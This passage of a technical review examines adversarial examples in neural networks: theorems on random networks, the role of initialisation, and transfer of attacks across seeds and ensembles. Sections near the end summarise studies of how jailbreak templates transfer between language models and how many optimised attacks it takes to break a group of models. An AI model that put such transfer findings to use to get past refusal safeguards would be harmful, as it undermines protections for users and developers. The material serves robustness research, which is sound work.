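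The proof has three main steps:

1. The output is a sum of $k$ independent terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. Its typical size is therefore a constant, whatever $k$ and $d$ are.
2. The gradient with respect to the input also has a length of constant order. If it stayed the same along the way, the output would reach zero after a constant distance.
3. The gradient does stay almost the same. The curvature in any direction is at most about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, so moving a constant distance changes the gradient very little.

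This confirms Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that near-linear behaviour causes adversarial inputs, at least for random networks.

Daniely and Schacham had proved the first result of this kind. Their result applied to ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and they used many small gradient steps rather than one. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth and a wide range of widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other activation functions.

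These theorems cover fully connected networks, but most image classifiers in this field are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial inputs, but not that these exist at the shortest possible distance. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They showed that, for large enough networks and typical inputs, one gradient step finds an adversarial input at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ with probability at least 95%. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

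Changing the scale of the initial weights offers little protection against adversarial inputs. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without constant terms by 10 multiplies its output by a positive number, so the output's sign stays the same for every input and the decision boundary doesn't move. The theorems also hold for nearly every draw of the weights, so trying another seed is unlikely to help.

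Some random networks resist small changes to their input, but only because they hardly respond to it at all, so they aren't useful defences. Montanari and Wu give the example of units that output zero until their weighted sum exceeds 1. If the signals are tiny, no unit responds and a small change to the input has no effect. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network is almost constant if its depth grows fast enough with the input dimension.

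### A robustness guarantee at the same distance

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a seemingly opposite result for random networks in the limit of infinite width, where the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. With high probability, the distance from a $d$-dimensional input $x$ to the nearest classification boundary is at least about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

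Both results can be true because the attack theorems give an upper bound of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ on the distance to the boundary, and De Palma and colleagues prove a lower bound that is not much smaller. Montanari and Wu's theorem also applies to infinitely wide networks, so the difference between the results isn't due to width.

The guarantee is also weak in absolute terms. For an image with 3,072 values of size 1 and a network that keeps the full resolution until its final layers, the explicit formula rules out a change of label with 95% probability if the changes to all the values add up to less than about 0.02. Going by the $1/\sqrt{d}$ scaling alone, that total would be about 55. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp, so the guarantee is informative about how robustness scales with dimension but gives little practical protection.

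They also proved that a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights is much less dangerous. For the same kind of network, an input of any dimension can move 30% of its own length in such a direction with at least an even chance of keeping its label the whole way. This is another case where a network resists noise better than it resists an attacker.

### Does training remove the weakness?

An untrained network's answers aren't useful, so these theorems matter in practice only if the weakness remains after training. De Palma and colleagues compared random networks with trained ones of the same design. On MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, the typical distance from a test image to an adversarial input was about the same before and after training. On CIFAR-10, with the ten classes sorted into two groups, training reduced that distance by a factor of about three.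 De Palma and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks may have relied on noise-like signals, since their accuracy was 16 points lower on test images than on training images.

Similar distances before and after training don't prove that a network inherited its weakness from its initial weights, because training could have removed the initial weakness and created another. The lazy regime offers a clearer explanation of how the initial weakness could persist.

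Suppose a linear model is trained on images with 784 pixels that vary in only 500 directions, perhaps because some pixels are always black. Every gradient is a combination of training images, so the part of the weight vector in the other 284 directions keeps its random initial value, as with Ma and colleagues' faint patterns. With initial weights of typical size $1/28$, this part has a length of about $\sqrt{284}/28 = 0.60$. If an image's score is 1 away from the boundary, an attacker who uses only these directions needs a change of length 1.7, or 0.17 if the initial weights are ten times as large.

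If new images also lack variation in these directions, accuracy on them does not suffer, so ordinary testing would miss the problem. The random seed determines the direction of the weakness. Its severity depends on the scale of the initial weights, so smaller ones would reduce it. Weight decay would also gradually shrink the leftover weights.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) report in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* that large initial weights can do similar harm even with unlimited data. Their networks square the weighted sum in each hidden unit and learn a quadratic function of Gaussian inputs. They measure sensitivity as the average squared length of the input gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target function.

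In one analysis of lazy training, average sensitivity was the sum of two parts, one from what the network learned and one from the untrained network. The untrained network's part did not affect average test error, so large initial weights made the network less robust without making it less accurate. Simulations with 450 input dimensions and a million training examples agreed with the formulas from the analysis.

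However, these two findings are hard to reconcile in this model. In the linear approximation, moving every hidden weight halfway to zero cancels the untrained network's output exactly, apart from a constant that training can also adjust. Training to the lowest possible error should therefore remove that output. If some remained, it would on average add as much to the test error, measured relative to the target, as to the sensitivity. The case for an inherited weakness is stronger when the data are limited, as in the pixel example.

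Dohmatob and Bietti also considered feature learning, in which SGD trains the hidden weights fully. In the limit of large networks and unlimited data, the final sensitivity didn't depend on the initial draw. Networks at least as wide as the input had the same sensitivity as the target function. Narrower ones could be less sensitive, but only because they failed to learn part of the target.

### Training that leads to fragile networks

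Training can still favour networks that are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, even if the initial weights have no lasting effect. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) prove this for two-layer ReLU networks. Both papers analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full training set with infinitely small steps, so mini-batch noise cannot be the cause of the vulnerability.

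A simplified example with clustered data shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs have $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ dimensions and form 100 clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ each have length 1,000 and are at right angles to one another. Half the clusters have the label $y_j = +1$ and half have $-1$. The examples lie about 10 from their centres, while any two centres are about 1,414 apart, so the classes are very well separated.

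A robust network for this problem uses one hidden unit per cluster, with a threshold:

$$f_{\text{robust}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{100} y_j \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{2\mu_j \cdot x}{d} - 1\Big)$$

When the input is at the centre of a cluster, that cluster's unit outputs 1 and all the others output 0. An attacker who starts there must move the input a distance of 707 to reach the boundary, which is halfway to a centre of the other class.

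A simpler network uses only two hidden units. One adds up the signals for all the positive clusters, and the other does the same for the negative ones:

$$f_{\text{sum}}(x) = \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_{y_j = +1}\frac{\mu_j \cdot x}{d}\Big) - \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_{y_j = -1}\frac{\mu_j \cdot x}{d}\Big)$$

This network also classifies every centre correctly. At a positive centre, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Suppose the attacker subtracts 1% of every positive centre from the input and adds 1% of every negative centre. The first unit falls by $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ and the second rises by 0.5, so the two are tied, and a slightly larger change flips the answer. The alteration consists of 100 pieces of length 10 at right angles to one another, so its total length is $\sqrt{100} \times 10 = 100$, a seventh of the distance needed against the robust network.

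Researchers call this kind of solution feature averaging. Spreading the weight helped against $\ell_2$ attacks in the dropout example because every input contained all 100 copies of the signal. Here, each input contains only one cluster's feature, but the unit responds to all 50 features of its class, and the attacker can change each of them a little.

Training favours such solutions because it favours small weights. Once gradient flow with the usual loss has fitted the data well enough, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Earlier work by other researchers had shown that this direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

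$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i.$$

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the minimum. In the example, the squared weights and thresholds of the robust network add up to about 200. For the two-unit network, the total is about 0.03 if the weight is split evenly between the two layers. The robust network needs large thresholds so that each unit does not respond to the other clusters, and those thresholds add a lot to its total.

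The example illustrates the preference but doesn't prove that training ends at this two-unit network. Vardi and colleagues proved the general result by showing that every stationary point is fragile. For $m$ training examples that are nearly at right angles to each other, with a fair share in each class, a single alteration of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the network's classification of every example when subtracted from the positive ones and added to the negative ones. With one example at each of the 100 centres, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is 100, the same length as in the two-unit network.

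A network of any width becomes vulnerable to adversarial inputs if training fits the data well enough, whatever the scale or random seed of its initial weights. The adversarial change to an input depends only on the training data, so in this setting it also works on networks trained from other initial weights.

Vardi and colleagues' theorem mainly covers datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions. In their experiments, the same kind of alteration still fooled networks on almost every training example when the dataset was much larger. Frei and colleagues removed this limit by restricting the number of clusters and how closely their centres align. They proved that the trained network classifies new examples well, but that an alteration much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ can flip its answers. Their result applies to feature learning, so avoiding the lazy regime isn't enough to make a network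 robust.

These proofs refute the idea that training finds a robust solution whenever one exists. They don't establish what happens in a modern image classifier, which has many layers and is trained for a limited time, usually on less neatly arranged data.

### Initialisation schemes under attack

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, argue that designers can make networks more robust by choosing the initial weights carefully. They define adversarial risk as the average, over inputs, of the largest change in output that an attacker can cause within a budget $\varepsilon$. For a network with $T$ layers trained for $t$ epochs, they derive the upper bound

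$$\varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big).$$

Here $W_0^{(i)}$ denotes the initial weights of layer $i$, and $W_*^{(i)}$ its weights at the local optimum that training approaches. The bound grows with the initial weights and the number of epochs. Ennadir and colleagues take this to suggest that large initial weights and long training make a network more vulnerable.

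But the actual risk can be lower than an upper bound. Suppose two runs of a one-layer network start from weights of norm 1 and norm 10, and after ten epochs both have reached the same optimum, of norm 1. The two networks are now identical and equally vulnerable, but the bound is $3{,}072\,\varepsilon$ for the first and $12{,}288\,\varepsilon$ for the second because it includes the initial weights.

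The factor $2^t$ comes from a worst case in which every step may carry the weights farther from the optimum, even though training is meant to bring them closer. After 300 epochs, the number used in the graph experiments, the factor is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Ennadir and colleagues note that it grows much more slowly with a small learning rate. They also derive a bound for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. In that bound, the influence of the initial weights shrinks as training continues. Deep networks don't have such losses, but the difference between the two bounds shows how much the predicted influence of the initial weights depends on the assumptions.

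Their experiments are more direct evidence. Most of them use graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The main datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, are citation networks in which each node is a paper. The attacker adds or removes links, up to a limit of between 10% and 40% of the original number.

Ennadir and colleagues varied the spread of Gaussian initial weights and repeated each experiment ten times. Networks that started with larger weights lost more accuracy under attack. At attack budgets of 30% and 40%, the difference between scales was 5 to 15 points. Scaling up uniform and orthogonal initial weights had a similar effect. Across all their experiments, they report gaps of up to 50% between initialisation schemes.

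With more training epochs, the graph networks' accuracy under attack first rose and then fell, while their clean accuracy rose until it levelled off. The fall fits the direction of the bound, but it could also result from overfitting or a bias towards fragile solutions.

The gap was even larger for an ordinary network on MNIST. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, accuracy differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and worst initialisation schemes, although it was similar on clean digits. The attack used the same step size and 100 steps for every network, so part of the gap may exist because those settings suited some networks better than others. A test with several attacks, such as AutoAttack, would give a more reliable comparison.

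These results are good evidence that the choice of initialisation scheme can affect robustness, at least in small networks. They don't show that the lazy regime is the cause, because changing the scale also changes how quickly and how well a network trains. They also don't measure the effect of the seed, since Ennadir and colleagues compared scales and schemes and used repeated runs to reduce the influence of any one random draw.

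## Whether networks from different seeds fail on the same inputs

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks built on a network trained from one seed often transferred to networks trained from other seeds. They had thought it natural to expect such transfer to be rare, because each seed would give a network different weaknesses.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compares two MNIST networks with two hidden layers each, one with 100 units per layer and one with 200. For each network, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to every training digit that made the network misclassify it. The changes built against the wider network caused a 20.3% error rate in the narrower one, and those built against the narrower network caused 6.6% in the wider one. Gaussian noise larger than these changes caused no errors in either network.

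Most of these alterations still failed on the other network. In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into halves. They trained two networks of different widths on one half and a third network on the other half, and then attacked test digits. They tried each alteration at its smallest successful length, about 0.06 per pixel, and again after stretching it to 0.1 per pixel in the same direction. The two figures in each cell are for the two directions of attack:

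| What the two networks had in common | Errors, smallest alteration | Errors, stretched alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Same training digits, different widths | 26.2%, 6.3% | 98%, 96% |
| Different training digits, same widths | 5.9%, 8.2% | 43%, 27% |
| Different training digits, different widths | 5.1%, 8.2% | 22%, 50% |

Making the alterations 60 to 70% larger raised the error rate to almost 100% when alterations made for one network were tested on another trained on the same data. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of less than 3%.

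None of these comparisons isolates the seed, because every pair also differed in width or training data. Training also used L-BFGS, without mini-batch noise. Still, two networks that differ only in their initial weights would presumably be at least as alike as the pair in the first row.

### Why longer attacks transfer

Two linear models are enough to show why length matters so much. Let their weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, and take an input at distance $r$ from both decision boundaries. An attacker who moves the input a distance $t$ along $w_A$ brings it $t$ closer to A's boundary but only $ct$ closer to B's. Model A fails once $t$ exceeds $r$, and model B fails once $t$ exceeds

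$$\frac{r}{c}.$$

At $c = 0.5$, an attack on A must be twice the minimum length to fool B as well. Two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018, and at that value the attack would have to be about 55 times the minimum length.

If each weight vector is the sum of a part common to both models and a part particular to its seed, all at right angles to one another, then $c$ is the common part's fraction of the squared length. At $c = 0.25$, three-quarters of the squared length is particular to each model, but an attack four times the minimum length still fools both. Zimmer and Karame measured a median similarity of about 0.25 between a surrogate and targets trained at high learning rates. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows changes about ten times as long as Ge and colleagues needed, on average, against a standard network. Two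 networks can therefore have mostly different weaknesses and still share enough of them for attacks to transfer.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different networks. They moved MNIST digits in the direction of an attack on one undefended network and reached its boundary after an average distance of 1.64. In the same direction, the boundary of another undefended network was on average 0.32 nearer or farther. A change about 20% longer than the minimum needed to cross the first boundary is therefore typically enough to cross both. When the second network had gone through adversarial training, the average gap grew to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop the attacks of length 5 that they used.

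### What the networks have in common

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of adversarial inputs offers one reason for the overlap. If networks behave almost linearly and learn from the same data, they should end up with similar linear functions. The direction of an alteration then matters more than its exact end point. Szegedy and colleagues' results fit this well. Alterations of 0.14 per pixel, built against a linear classifier with very strong weight decay, caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in their two networks with hidden layers.

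Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a related explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In their view, the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can reverse. Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of 0.1 in pictures of cats and −0.1 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that used only the sign of this pattern would be right about 98% of the time. But an attacker could lower the pattern's strength by 0.2 in an average cat picture, and the classifier would label it as a dog. Relying on the pattern lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so networks from different seeds should all learn it. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a similar explanation, in which classifiers that depend on the same weak features fail on the same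 inputs.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues in effect tested this idea by building an alteration without a network. For the task of telling 3s from 7s, they subtracted the average 7 from the average 3 and moved every digit a distance of 4 along this difference, towards the other class. People could still read the digits easily. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Like the alteration in Vardi and colleagues' theorem, this one depends only on the data, so the choice of seed could not have affected it.

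A network can also have many weak directions at once, which makes overlap between networks more likely. An alteration of length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\alpha\|g\|$, where $g$ is the input gradient and $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the alteration and the gradient. The squared cosines of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can have a cosine of $\alpha$ or more. Tramèr and colleagues show how to construct that many, up to rounding. If the alteration can be five times as long as an attacker would need along the gradient, a cosine of 0.2 is enough, which gives 25 orthogonal directions of attack.

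Using this construction on MNIST with perturbations of length 5, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled one fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only two of about 15 directions transferred, though random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the distance to the boundary grows with each further dimension of a network's adversarial subspace, with most of the growth in the first few.

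Different models don't always fail on the same adversarial inputs, however. Tramèr and colleagues changed two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the product of their values was negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic model can classify the images perfectly using this product, but a linear model cannot use it. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks on either one no longer worked on the other, whereas over 60% had transferred before the change. The models had learned different features because only the quadratic one could represent the product. Two networks of the same design can represent the same features, so changing only the seed is less likely to separate their weaknesses.

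### Alignment in the first steps of training

Two networks can become vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions before either has learned anything useful. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks from independent random weights, with the data in different orders. At each step, BenShmuel measured the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions for each of 100 test images and averaged the results.

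In one experiment, two fully connected networks learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The angle started close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions. After one step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, it had fallen below 40°. Both networks still had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing; one began to improve only at step 3 and the other at step 10. Chance cannot explain such a small angle, because the smallest among 100,000 pairs of random vectors with 3,072 entries was 85.3°.

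The first layer suggests a reason. As in Ma and Ying's argument, its weight gradient is $\delta x^\top$ and its input gradient is $W^\top\delta$. A step on a single training image $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta x^\top$. If $\delta$ stays about the same, this changes the input gradient by

$$-\eta\,\|\delta\|^2\,x.$$

The random weights affect how much a training image changes a first-layer unit's weights, but the change always lies along the same line as the image. Images have a lot in common, so even different batches push two networks along similar lines. BenShmuel's measurements agree with this. After one SGD step on separate batches of 30 images, the average angle between the updates to two first-layer units was 73° to 76°, and it hardly mattered whether the units belonged to the same network.

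Adam strengthens the effect because its first step moves every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. With $d = 3{,}072$ inputs and the common initialisation variance of $1/d$, initial weights have a typical size of 0.018. A step of 0.01 is more than half that size, so training can quickly outweigh the random starting values. With SGD, the alignment was weaker and needed a high learning rate.

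These angles don't establish that attacks transfer so early. BenShmuel subtracted any angle above 90° from 180°, so two networks with opposite adversarial directions count as perfectly aligned, even though an attack on one would make the other more confident in its answer. BenShmuel measured angles and accuracy, but not how often an attack on one network fooled the other.

The early steps may have a lasting effect. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks to convergence with Adam, at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. Accuracy was about the same at both rates, but the final angles between the paired networks' adversarial directions were very different, which BenShmuel tentatively attributes to stronger early alignment at the higher rate. If that is right, a surrogate and a target both trained at a low learning rate could still have fairly different weaknesses. Zimmer and Karame's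 results for low learning rates would then be harder to dismiss as the effect of a mismatch in learning rate between surrogate and target.

### Evidence that weaknesses differ

*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) argues that researchers should not assume that adversarial inputs transfer between networks. In its experiments, the defender trains 10, 20 or 50 networks of the same design on the same data, from different initial weights. The attacker knows everything about one of them. For each prediction, the defender picks a network at random from all of them, including the one the attacker knows.

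The attacks used the Carlini–Wagner method, with an extra requirement that the wrong class beat the others by a set margin. A larger margin pushes the input farther past the boundary and requires a longer alteration. The attacked network itself classified almost none of the altered images correctly at any margin. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* gives these results for a network drawn from a pool of ten:

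| Margin | CIFAR-10: average length | CIFAR-10: accuracy | MNIST: average length | MNIST: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 81.6% | 1.59 | 96.4% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 78.9% | 1.91 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 72.9% | 2.21 | 85.1% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 58.9% | 2.84 | 52.9% |

Clean accuracy was about 84% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST, so the smallest alterations barely harmed the other networks. This is evidence that each network's boundary has its own fine detail. But the protection shrank steadily as the alterations got larger. The attacked network's presence in the pool doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy on MNIST at the largest margin was only 59.6% even with a pool of 50.

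Differences in attack strength explain most of the disagreement with earlier work. The longest CIFAR-10 alterations averaged 1.15 in length, while a budget of 8/255 allows lengths up to 1.74. The longest MNIST alterations averaged 2.84, compared with the 5 that Tramèr and colleagues used. The paper also treats transfer as a consequence of the severity of the attack.

Some of the attacks were also weak for their budget. In a test with PGD at a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, the attacked CIFAR-10 network still classified 43.5% of images correctly, and the randomly drawn network classified 71.7% correctly. A strong white-box attack usually leaves an ordinary network with less than 10% accuracy. Zimmer and Karame's transfer attack, which combined ten surrogates, reduced CIFAR-10 networks with default settings to 0% accuracy at 8/255. Keeping the networks from other seeds secret therefore gives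 little protection against a determined attacker at the usual budget.

The paper also attributes differences between datasets to how widely the weights vary across the pool. Its traffic-sign networks had the least variation in their weights and were the least resistant to transfer. But variation in the weights is a poor measure of variation in behaviour, because swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes many weights without changing the network's output for any input.

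Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, also concluded that every network has its own weak spots. They trained several networks of the same design from different initial weights, attacked the same image on each, and plotted the resulting adversarial inputs along two randomly chosen input dimensions. The points were widely scattered.

A plot like this would show scatter even if attacks transferred well. If two alterations have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and roughly Gaussian entries, their signs match on two-thirds of the pixels, but match on both of two randomly chosen pixels only 44% of the time. For unrelated alterations the figure is 25%, and a handful of points can't reveal the difference. Yet in the linear example, an attack at twice the minimum length would fool both networks at this similarity. Wang and colleagues did not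 measure how often one network's adversarial inputs fooled the others, so their plot doesn't contradict the evidence for transfer.

### Jailbreaks across pretraining runs

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of what the seed changes, using language models. They asked whether the same jailbreaks work on models from different pretraining runs. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, and pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

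Chang and colleagues used models with one billion weights from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a particular choice and filtering of text. The runs had no dropout, and the seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave every model the same further training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They did this twice per model, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

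Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from published test sets, 20 times per prompt. A separate classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and the share of non-refusals was the model's failure rate on that prompt. Chang and colleagues correlated the failure rates of every pair of models across the prompts. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, they divided the correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B}$, where $\rho$ measures how consistent a model's failure rates are between two halves of its answers. Two identical models should then have a corrected correlation close to 1.

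| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data on top of that lowered it by another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. On the main recipe, the pretraining run had a slightly larger effect in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and using different safety examples made almost no difference.

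A correlation of 0.811 is still high, but much of it comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues examined a subset of 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates (reusable wrappers for a request). When they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The pretraining run thus strongly influences which particular combinations of template and request succeed.

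The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variance between models in average failure rate. The pretraining run within a recipe accounted for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with exactly the same initial weights and data order. The runs differed only in hardware, software and the small variations that graphics processors introduce, for instance when they add numbers in a different order and round differently. Models from these runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only 0.030 higher than models trained from different seeds on the same data recipe.

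They then separated the two choices that the seed controls. One new run took its initial weights from one original run and its data order from another, and a second new run did the opposite.

| What the two pretraining runs shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

Sharing one of the two choices had no detectable effect, and sharing both had only a small one. Tiny differences apparently grow during training until they change which prompts succeed. Keeping the seed secret therefore gives a defender almost no protection, because even someone who knew it could not reproduce the model's particular weaknesses by repeating the training on other machines. These results come from repeats of a single run, so other runs might depend more on their seeds.

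### How well a jailbreak carries over

The most successful attack template on one model remained the most successful in 67% of cases when only the order of the later training examples changed. With a new pretraining seed, it did so in only 27% of cases, still far above the roughly 1% expected by chance if all 91 templates were equally good. Each template's score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts, so sampling noise also causes some of the changes in which template ranks first. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another run on the same data, but in only 2.2% with a model from the same run.

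The exact ranking of attacks varies a lot from run to run, but an attacker only needs a template that works, not the best one. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that succeeded most often on one model and tried them on others. On a model from a different pretraining run with the same data, these prompts succeeded 93.1% as often as on the original. Changing the data as well reduced this only to 91.9%.

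However, a model's pattern of failures can reliably identify it. Chang and colleagues used these patterns to match models from the same pretraining run correctly in all 75 cases, and a random set of 50 prompts was enough for 98% accuracy. Both the shared and the individual weaknesses are large enough to measure, as in the linear example.

The experiment doesn't establish how well an attack optimised against one model would work on another, because every model received the same fixed prompts, none of them tailored to a particular model. Optimised prompts might rely more on one model's quirks and transfer less well, or they might push the model so far from refusing that they transfer better. The models are also small by current standards. The automatic judge put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but a check of its labels suggested about 28%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from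 four models themselves, and their labels still showed a gap between pretraining runs, so the judge's errors don't explain the main finding.

### How many attacks it takes to break a group

Transfer rates compare two networks at a time. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, instead count how many different attacks it takes to fool most of a group. For a given input and a group of $M$ models, they define systemic adversarial robustness as

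$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{k}{M},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool at least a share $1-\delta$ of the models. Each model needs to fail on only one of them. Suppose the goal is to fool 17 of 20 models. If one altered digit fools 12 models and another fools 5 more, the value is $2/20 = 0.1$. If every model requires its own attack, the value is 0.85.

Finding the true minimum is impractical for large problems, so a greedy search estimates it. The search runs PGD to raise the average loss of all the models at once, removes the models that fail, attacks the rest, and continues until enough have failed. It may miss a more efficient set of attacks, so it can overestimate the group's robustness.

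One study compared three groups of 20 MNIST classifiers. The networks in the least diverse group had one hidden layer of 256 units, saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their initial weights. In the middle group, the training data and settings varied too. The most diverse group also mixed fully connected and convolutional designs. At a budget of 0.05, this group required clearly more attacks than the other two, and it kept an advantage at larger budgets. Varying only the initial weights therefore gave less protection than also varying the designs.

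Part of this advantage may come from the individual networks rather than from their diversity. Sixteen of the 20 networks in the most diverse group were convolutional, and convolutional networks may be harder to fool on MNIST. The definition also assigns the maximum value of 1 when no set of attacks can fool enough models, so a group of individually robust networks scores well even if its members share the same weaknesses. This matters most at small budgets, where many attacks fail.

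A second experiment avoids much of this problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took the 20 most diverse networks and trained them further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single "teacher" network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the group fell substantially, but the attacks' success rate against individual networks hardly changed. Learning from the same teacher made the networks' weaknesses more alike, even though their designs and initial weights differed.

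They found a similar effect in language models, using prompts optimised against several models at once. In a group of eight models from five developers, breaking all eight took an average of 5.4 attacks per harmful request. After further training on reasoning text from one model, DeepSeek-R1, the average fell to 4.1. A model that complies with the plain request counts as broken without any attack, so weaker refusals could explain part of the fall. In a group of ten smaller models, however, the same kind of training lowered systemic robustness at 85% coverage by 15.0% but the robustness of individual models by only 5.3%.

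## Averaging networks trained from different seeds

Networks trained from different seeds share some weaknesses but not others. Averaging their predictions should reduce the effect of the weaknesses that differ but not of the shared ones, so the benefit depends on how much their weaknesses overlap.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks of the same design trained from different seeds. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a way to judge how far to trust a prediction. They trained every network on the whole dataset, gave each its own initial weights and order of examples, and averaged the class probabilities. They also tried bagging, an older method that trains each network on its own random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct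 examples, and the ensembles got worse. Random initial weights and example order made the networks different enough without bagging.

### How averaging reduces error

The effect is easiest to see with squared error. Let $K$ networks each predict a number, and let $e_k$ be the error of network $k$. Write $A$ for the average squared error of one network, and $C$ for the average product of two different networks' errors on the same input. The averaged prediction then has a squared error of

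$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{KA + K(K-1)C}{K^2} = C + \frac{A - C}{K}.$$

Averaging divides the part of the error particular to each network by $K$ and leaves the shared part, $C$, unchanged. If $A = 1$ and $C = 0.6$, averaging two networks reduces the error to 0.8 and averaging four reduces it to 0.7, but adding more networks can't reduce it below 0.6.

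Real classifiers behave much like this. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues averaged up to ten networks on ImageNet:

| Networks averaged | Error of the top guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 19.1% |
| 10 | 18.7% |

Adding the second network produced about half of the total reduction in error. Fitting the formula to the first and last rows predicts 20.2% for two networks and 19.1% for five, close to the measured errors. The fit is only a rough guide, because the formula describes squared error and the table gives the share of wrong labels. It suggests that the error would level off at about 18.3%, so averaging any number of networks would leave more than four-fifths of a single network's error.

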